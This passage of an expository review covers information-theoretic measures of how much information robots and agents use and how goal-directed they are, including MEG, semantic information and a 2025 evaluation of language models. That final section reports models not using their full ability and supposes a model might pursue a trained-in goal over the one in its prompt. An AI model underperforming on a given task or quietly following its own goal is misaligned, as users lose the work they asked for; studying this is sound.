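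In further tests on a simulated four-legged robot, agents that used fewer bits coped better with heavier limbs and slippery ground. When an adversary made small, harmful changes to the robot's state, agents that used 3 bits or more per observation ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents that use few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for. They also note that a learner may need to explore the states that are hardest to compress.

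### Robots that ignore what doesn't matter

Two earlier papers on robots also aimed for better performance in unfamiliar conditions. In *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2018) looked for a small set of task-relevant variables on which a robot could base its actions, instead of estimating its full state. The method required an explicit model of the robot and its sensors. In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) replaced the model with learning by trial and error, which makes the method usable with cameras.

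The robot's network turns each observation and its previous variables x̃ into new variables, and chooses its action from these. Training minimises

β × (total cost) + Σₜ I(xₜ;x̃ₜ),

where x is the true state. Pacelli and Majumdar used MINE to estimate the information. They trained agents with several values of β, and selected the one with the lowest estimate among those that kept the cost within a set limit.

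In the simplest task, a robot moves along a line between a wall and a pit of lava and must stop at a target in between. An ordinary agent learned to go straight to the target. The task-driven agent learned to go left until it hit the wall, then right a fixed distance, which works wherever it starts. The wall takes the place of a sensor, as in Polani's grid.

In a second task, a robot had to catch a ball using a camera, with a brick wall in the background. In a third, a robot arm had to pick up a mug, which stood at a limited range of angles during training and at any angle in the test. The table compares the two kinds of agent in all three tasks, and lower figures are better.

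| Task and condition | Ordinary agent | Task-driven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lava: average cost in training | 31 | 36 |
| Lava: average cost with a very noisy sensor | 172 | 37 |
| Ball: average miss in training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Ball: average miss with very noisy images | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
| Mug: failed grasps in training | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Mug: failed grasps with the mug at any angle | 18.2% | 13.2% |

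When the researchers changed the wall behind the ball, the task-driven agent outperformed the other agent with six of seven new backgrounds. The exception was a reddish wall much like the one in training. With some of the other six, both agents missed by more than a metre. The improvement must be a side effect of relying less on the image, because the penalty covered only information about the positions and speeds of the robot and the ball, so it can't have directly taught the agent to ignore the wall.

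None of these results are in bits. Pacelli and Majumdar report costs, and use the estimated information only to choose between agents. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the cost under new conditions, but they note that using it requires an estimate of the information that is not too low. MINE's estimates tend to be too low, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the trained robots. The experiments support the method as a practical way to make robots more reliable, but they don't measure how much information the robots use.

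### What no robot could do with a given sensor

Majumdar and colleagues asked how well any robot could possibly do with a particular sensor, however large its network and however long its training. Scale the reward for a single decision so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let R₀ be the best average that a blind robot can get. With a sensor reading O, no robot can average more than the largest R for which

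R log₂ (R/R₀) + (1−R) log₂ [(1−R)/(1−R₀)] ≤ I(S;O).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability R and one that does so with probability R₀.

To see why, suppose we replace the robot's sensor reading with one from an unrelated occasion. Its action is then independent of the state, so the robot can't average more than R₀. The KL divergence between the real pairs of state and reading and these mismatched pairs is I(S;O). No calculation on the pairs can increase this divergence. Determining whether the robot succeeds is such a calculation, so its success rates in the two situations can't differ by more than the formula allows.

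For the mouse that has to find cheese on its left or right, R₀ is 0.5. If its sensor supplies 0.278 bits, the formula limits the mouse to 80% success, which it can reach if those bits are about the side. If the sensor instead supplies 2 bits about only the cheese's colour, the limit is 100%, even though the mouse can do no better than guess. The limit can be far too high when much of the sensor's information is irrelevant, because the formula accounts for the task only through R₀.

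Majumdar and colleagues applied it to a simulated robot that has to get past six randomly placed pillars by choosing one of ten manoeuvres. Its depth sensor measures distances along several rays, with some error, and occasionally misses a pillar. With 5 rays, no robot can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. They estimated this limit from samples, so it holds with 95% confidence. A trained network with 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time. The 50-ray sensor is therefore better for this task, and more training with 5 rays could not close the gap. Comparing two trained networks could not have established this, because the 5-ray network might have been poorly trained.

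Overestimating the information is safe in this calculation. The leave-one-out bound makes the limit on performance looser than necessary, but the limit remains valid.

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the formula backward from the last step. In a five-step version of the lava task, with a sensor that gives no information, their upper limit on the total reward was 3.5, and a robot can earn 3.425 by going left once and then right twice. The method must check every possible sequence of actions, so it quickly becomes impractical as tasks get longer. It also needs an accurate model of the sensor.

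### Bits used and bits required

The number of bits that a task requires is a minimum over all policies. A trained agent is only one policy, so for a given level of reward

charge ≥ information this agent uses ≥ information the task requires.

The first gap comes from the estimate, for example because RPC's model predicts badly. The second comes from the agent, whose network may respond to the colour of the sky because nothing in its training discouraged it. Better estimates can close the first gap but not the second. A lower limit from MINE or a contrastive estimator can't close the second either, because it applies only to the agent being measured, and another agent might need less information.

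The Walker task shows how large these gaps can be. Agents that compressed each observation separately earned a reward of about 530 at 0.3 bits per observation. RPC earned nearly seven times as much with the same number of bits, so an estimate based only on the other agents would have been far too low. A better method might earn even more, or need fewer bits for the same reward.

Training can show that some number of bits is enough by producing an agent that succeeds with that many. Showing that the number is necessary requires proving that no agent, trained or not, could succeed with fewer. The data-rate theorem proves this for linear systems, and the Blahut–Arimoto iteration finds the minimum for a single choice with known rewards. Training a deep network does not guarantee finding the minimum, because it may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

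The argument behind the sensor limit gives a lower limit on the requirement for a single decision. It also works with the action in place of the sensor reading, so an agent that averages R must have an I(S;A) at least as large as the left-hand side of the formula. Suppose the best fixed manoeuvre avoids the pillars 60% of the time and a trained robot avoids them 86% of the time. Any robot that succeeds that often needs at least 0.23 bits. If the trained robot's charge is 1.5 bits, the requirement for that success rate is between 0.23 and 1.5 bits. This range is wide, but unlike the charge alone, it rules out the possibility that the task needs almost no information.

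### Larger models

Rosas studied tasks small enough to avoid these problems. For larger tasks, Rosas suggests estimating the distances between state-action pairs from samples or with a trained network, but the experiments don't include either method. Eysenbach and colleagues, like Pacelli and Majumdar, trained small networks in simulators, so their results can't replace measurements on large models.

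A language model would be easier to measure than a robot in one respect. It gives a probability for every token, so one can calculate exactly how likely it is to give a particular reply to a prompt. One could then calculate how likely the same reply would be after each of many other prompts and use the leave-one-out bound to get an upper limit on how much information about the prompt the model uses. A contrastive lower limit would be much less useful for long replies, because with 1,000 prompts it could not exceed 10 bits, and McAllester and Stratos estimated 55 bits for translating a single sentence.

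Both figures would count everything in the reply that depends on the prompt. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly and also copies the questioner's tone, both would include the bits about tone, although the correct answer needs at most 1 bit. For a language-model agent that chooses among 16 software tools, one could measure the choice of tool separately from the wording of its messages. Each choice uses at most 4 bits, however long the prompt is, so even a modest sample could give a meaningful lower limit.

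## Whether required information can grade how goal-directed a system is

Relevant information is a property of a task and a level of reward, but one could also use it to grade how goal-directed a system is. The more bits a system's level of success requires, the more goal-directed it would be. A stone needs no information to roll to the bottom of a valley, so it would rank below a hiker looking for a hut in the same valley, who has to keep checking where she is.

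The case for the proposal is that surroundings vary, so a system that does the same thing whatever happens will miss most goals most of the time. Ashby's law and the data-rate theorem make this precise for regulators. If a system keeps reaching a goal that requires many bits of information, it must be responding to the facts that matter for that goal. The grade excludes responses that don't help, because relevant information is a minimum over all policies. It also depends only on the task and the reward, so it could apply to a bacterium, a person or a program.

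### Predicting behaviour from a goal

A rival measure starts from prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Choose a goal, in the form of a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome.
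2. For every average utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual actions, and compare its predictions with a uniform guess.

The policies in step 2 stand for agents of every level of skill that pursue the goal and are otherwise as random as possible. In an MDP, they are the soft policies of KL-regularised learning with a uniform default, one for each β. If N is the number of available actions, then

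MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of Σₜ [ln π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − ln(1/N)].

MacDermott and colleagues also give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse runs to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also does so 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's action is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under this model and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

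MEG can be read as evidence about whether a system is pursuing a goal. If the mouse finds the cheese on all ten trips, the total is 10 bits, so pursuing the cheese would make its behaviour 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as choosing by coin toss would.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility doesn't change MEG. If every reward doubles, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. MEG is zero for a system that acts uniformly at random, and it reaches its maximum of ln N per decision when the system always takes the only best action. It is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for such a mouse.

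If the goal is unknown, an observer chooses the variables it might concern and takes the highest MEG over all utility functions of those variables. A theorem helps with goals far in the future. Suppose the mouse's moves affect whether it is alive next week only through whether it gets the cheese today. Its MEG towards the cheese is at least as high as its MEG towards survival, so an observer can find evidence of a goal without waiting a week.

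MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra cell towards the cliff 30% of the time. The goal is worth +10, each cliff cell −10 and every other cell −1. In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but acted at random some of the time. In the other, it always followed the best policy, and the goal grew from one cell to four. The results are in nats:

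| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, goal of 1 cell | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, goal of 2 cells | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, goal of 3 cells | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, goal of 4 cells | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

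A few random moves reduced the MEG for the true reward to almost zero. This is probably because the models in step 2 are less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, so a fairly skilled model gives almost no probability to a step off the cliff. Only a model that is close to random everywhere fits a policy that sometimes takes such steps at random.

MacDermott and colleagues expected MEG for the true reward to fall as the number of goal cells grew, because doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal when more policies do well. It fell up to three cells, then rose slightly at four. MEG for an unknown goal stayed high throughout, because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal cells and so looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those. In theory, MEG for an unknown goal should never be lower than MEG for the true reward, provided the true reward is among the candidates.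 The first row shows that the search, which uses a neural network to represent the utility function, can miss the best candidate.

### Where MEG and relevant information part

MacDermott and colleagues don't compare MEG with relevant information, but a short derivation from their definition connects the two. For a single choice, the model's log probability is

ln π_β(a|s) = βU(s,a) − ln Z(s),

where U is the utility and Z(s) is the sum of exp[βU(s,a)] over all actions. Averaging over the system's choices gives

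MEG = the highest value, over all β, of β × (average utility) − (average of ln Z) + ln N.

The system's policy affects MEG here only through its average utility, so any two policies with the same average utility have the same MEG. The most random policy with that utility is best predicted by itself, so its MEG is the average of ln[π(a|s)/(1/N)], which is its KL divergence from a uniform default. MEG for a known goal is therefore the smallest KL divergence from that default among all policies that do as well as the system. The same is true in an MDP, because the values of intermediate states cancel when one adds up the steps.

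As with any default that ignores the state, this charge splits into two parts. For the most random policy that does as well as the system,

MEG = I(S;A) + D(p(a)‖uniform).

The mouse that finds its cheese 80% of the time goes left and right equally often, so the second part is zero. Its MEG of 0.19 nats is 0.278 bits, which equals the relevant information for 80% success. The mouse that makes all its mistakes on one side also succeeds 80% of the time and has the same MEG, but it uses 0.40 bits.

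If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, the relevant information is zero, as in the corridor with the goal at the left end. But the policy's divergence from a uniform default and MEG are both 1 bit. In general, relevant information for a single choice can't exceed MEG, and the difference between them includes any fixed preference that the goal calls for.

Behaviour in this one setting can't show whether a mouse is pursuing the cheese or can only turn left. Always putting the cheese in the same place doesn't make a mouse lose interest in it, which seems to favour MEG, but a clockwork mouse that can only turn left would also have a MEG of 1 bit. Ten successful trips are strong evidence that the mouse isn't choosing at random, but they don't count against a habit of turning left. Either relevant information rates both mice too low, or MEG rates one of them too high.

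### A copier, a thermostat, new labels and a safe

Another example is a toy mouse that runs left if the cheese is red or yellow and right if it is blue or white. Its policy information is 1 bit, but it finds the cheese only half the time, a success rate that requires no information. Policy information would therefore be a poor measure of goal-directedness, while required information is correctly zero, as is MEG towards the cheese.

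Both results depend on what counts as the goal. If the toy earned a reward for matching sides to colours, it would need 1 bit and have the maximum MEG. MacDermott and colleagues warn that with a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative.

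A thermostat is a harder case for the proposal. In *Math for AI Safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) places a thermostat, a chess engine and a person on a rising scale of agency, and asks what exactly increases along it. It doesn't seem to be the number of bits required. A thermostat that checks the room every ten minutes, and finds it too cold half the time, makes 144 decisions a day at 1 bit each, for a total of 144 bits. A program that simulates thousands of possible days for a delivery company, and each morning picks the best of eight equally likely schedules, needs 3 bits a day.

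Counting bits per decision reverses the order but doesn't solve the problem, because the planner would also need 3 bits if somebody told it the number of the right schedule. Required information depends on how finely the action must fit the state, not on how hard it is to work out which action fits. MEG leaves out this difficulty too, with totals of 144 bits and 3 bits.

Relabelling the actions causes a different problem. When Polani shuffled the action labels in his grid, the information required rose about sevenfold, even though the agent walked the same routes. It would be strange to call the agent seven times as goal-directed. MEG towards the goal cell doesn't change, because shuffling the labels within a cell only rearranges the same probabilities.

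MEG has its own weakness, because adding actions to the list can change the score even when the agent needs no more information. Suppose the mouse that always finds its cheese works a machine with two buttons for left and one for right. It still needs only 1 bit. But a uniform guess over the three buttons gives left a probability of 2/3 and right 1/3, so going left is now less surprising and going right more so. MEG is log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits when the mouse goes left and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits when it goes right, or 1.08 on average. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can depend on how finely one describes the decisions.

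The last case is knowledge that a system had from the start. Someone who has memorised the six-digit combination of a safe can open it blindfolded. The combination never changes, so opening the safe requires no information about its state. But MEG for opening it is 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits, because a guess has one chance in a million of being right. The required information would also be 19.9 bits if we considered a million safes with different combinations, each with an owner who knows the right one. Whether the required information is zero or 19.9 bits depends on whether we treat the combination as a fixed part of the world or as a variable. The same choice arises for anything that evolution, a designer or earlier training has built into a system.

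### Changing the goal and the surroundings

A defender of the proposal can answer several of these cases by grading a system over many conditions instead of one. If an experimenter moves the cheese around, the clockwork mouse finds it only half the time and its grade is 0 bits, while a real mouse needs 1 bit to keep finding it. MEG now gives the same two numbers. The experimenter can also change the goal, and then the agent has to use information about the goal too.

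This kind of test also shows a thermostat's limits. Levine gives the example of connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Suppose the machine is a heater in half of the tests and an air conditioner in the rest, and the room is equally often too warm and too cold. The thermostat does the right thing half the time, no better than a coin toss, so its grade falls from 1 bit to 0.

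Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that supports this reply. The theorem applies to an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment, including changes that hide some of its observations. If we know the agent's utility function, in almost all cases we can work out an approximate causal model of the relevant part of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

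The method is to find the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose treatment A works only for patients with a certain gene, treatment B works only for those without it, and a doctor can't tell who has it. We tell the doctor what share of the patients have the gene, and vary that share. If the doctor switches from B to A at 40%, the doctor is acting as if 0.4 times A's cure rate equals 0.6 times B's. This means the doctor is treating A as 1.5 times as effective in the patients it suits. With enough switch points like this one, we can recover the whole model.

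The theorem covers agents that know which change has occurred and whose decisions don't affect the variables that help determine their reward. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers tasks with many steps. If an agent can achieve a large enough range of multi-step goals, the transition probabilities of its environment can be estimated from its policy. The error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n parts.

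These results make a good case that broad competence requires knowledge of the world, but they don't show that bits per decision measure that knowledge. A better controller that could detect which machine it has and do the right thing in every test would still need only 1 bit per decision, the same as an ordinary thermostat with an ordinary heater. An on-off switch can't carry more than 1 bit, however many kinds of machine the controller can deal with. Most of the controller's advantage comes from what it already knew about the machines before the test began.

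The grade also depends on the range of conditions. A narrow range can reduce the required information to zero, and any system will fail if the range is wide enough. A trout copes with currents, predators and moving prey, but it would fail a test that included dry land. There is no neutral list of disturbances and goals from which to compute a trout's grade.

MacDermott and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because two almost identical policies can have very different MEGs if they differ in the first move and so spend their time in different places. They suggest that testing a system after changing its environment might distinguish its real goals from ones that happen to fit its usual behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

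Required information is therefore more useful as a lower limit on the information a system uses than as a grade of how goal-directed it is. Success at a task that needs 3 bits per decision rules out many simple mechanisms, including all those that act without information about their situation. A lookup table could still succeed, however, and a system whose task needs little information may still have a goal.

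### Information that keeps a system in existence

Relevant information and MEG both require someone to specify the goal, or at least the candidate goals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, instead look for information that matters to the system itself. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing.

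Three thought experiments illustrate the idea. If we swap rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move hurricanes to other places with equally warm seas and cool air, an hour later they are in much the same condition as they would have been if left alone. Some birds store food and remember where it is. If we move them to random forests, they can't find their stores and are more likely to die within the year. The birds' memories therefore contain semantic information about their forest, while the rocks and hurricanes have little or none.

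To measure how much information a system needs, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble part of the link between the system and its environment. They sort the environment's states into groups and let the system's starting state depend only on the group. They then let events run as usual and check the system's viability, or how well it has kept itself in existence. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability unchanged. For example, if a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment and only the 1 bit that gives the location of food affects its viability, scrambling can remove the other 1,000 bits, so the semantic information is 1 bit.

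In the simulation, food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the middle three places. Merging them leaves three groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and the semantic information is the entropy of these groups, 1.37 bits.

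Relevant information for the same task is lower still. If the agent only has to eat, and can step left or right, the direction matters only when the food is at one of the ends, which happens two times in five. The agent can toss a coin otherwise, so the first step takes 0.4 bits. The two numbers differ because Kolchinsky and Wolpert keep the agent's own policy and sort whole states into groups, while relevant information allows any policy.

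Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish stored semantic information, which a system has at the start, from observed semantic information, which it picks up as it goes along. A bacterium that repeatedly senses the direction of food and swims towards it has the second kind. To measure this, they scramble the transfer entropy, which is the new information about the environment that enters the system at each step:

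I(Yₜ;Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ),

where X is the system and Y the environment. The distinction helps with the owner of the safe, whose knowledge is all stored. It doesn't help with facts that never vary, because a constant has no mutual information with anything and leaves nothing to scramble.

They also suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. One could then search for agents by looking for the boundaries and timescales that maximize this amount. They leave open which of their measures would be best for this search.

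Kolchinsky and Wolpert define existence as having low entropy. An organism can be alive in only a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged. One estimate puts that fraction at about 1 in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ for an *E. coli* bacterium. High entropy therefore makes death almost certain, though an organism can also be dead at low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, but they argue that it is less arbitrary than a utility function because it applies to any physical system and because almost any long-term goal requires a system to keep existing.

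The argument is reasonable for most organisms, but it leaves out goals that don't serve survival. Pacific salmon find their way back to the river where they hatched, spawn there and die. The information that guides them doesn't prolong their lives. A chess program's computer runs equally well whether the program wins or loses, so the program has no semantic information about the board.

### Language models that don't use all their ability

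All of these measures can give a low score to a system that tries hard and isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier work, including MEG, often equates goal-directedness with performance. The derivation above bears them out, since MEG for a known goal depends only on average utility. They define goal-directedness instead as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal:

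GD = (actual reward − random reward) / (reward with full use of capabilities − random reward).

Suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest blocks. Picking two at random gives 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm if it used all its ability, and it reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly still scores 1 if it builds the tallest tower its ability allows.

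To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests. The tasks used blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure them any number of times, with a random error of about 10% in each measurement. In one task it built the tallest tower it could from two blocks. In another it divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added stacking, with random disturbances and irrelevant text, and a fourth combined everything.

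They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking any more. Its towers were not the best possible. Measuring each block four times instead of once would have halved the error and supplied at most one more bit about each height.

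Long prompts don't fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model. Skill alone didn't determine the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at stacking blocks as a separate exercise but no better than the others when stacking was part of a larger task, so their scores were lower.

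The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would appear to have little ability and would receive the top score for using it. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might instead be pursuing a goal its developers trained into it, such as keeping its answers short. All eight models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

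*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent in altered environments and on tasks with several goals, and also examines the agent's internal representations. Looking inside a system could help when its behaviour doesn't show how goal-directed it is, as with the clockwork mouse.

The mouse example shows how much the measures disagree. In the table, the mouse's survival depends on finding the cheese, and its viability is its chance of surviving. Unless stated otherwise, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

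| Mouse | Relevant information for its success | MEG towards the cheese | Semantic information | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Always goes left, where the cheese always is | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Sees the side but goes by colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has poor eyesight, does its best and is right 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 |
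| Sees perfectly but carelessly goes the wrong way 20% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit | 0.6 |

The last two mice behave identically, so relevant information and MEG can't distinguish them. Semantic information and GD can, but they rank the mice in opposite orders. The careless mouse has more semantic information because it knows more that bears on its survival, but a lower GD because it doesn't make full use of what it knows.
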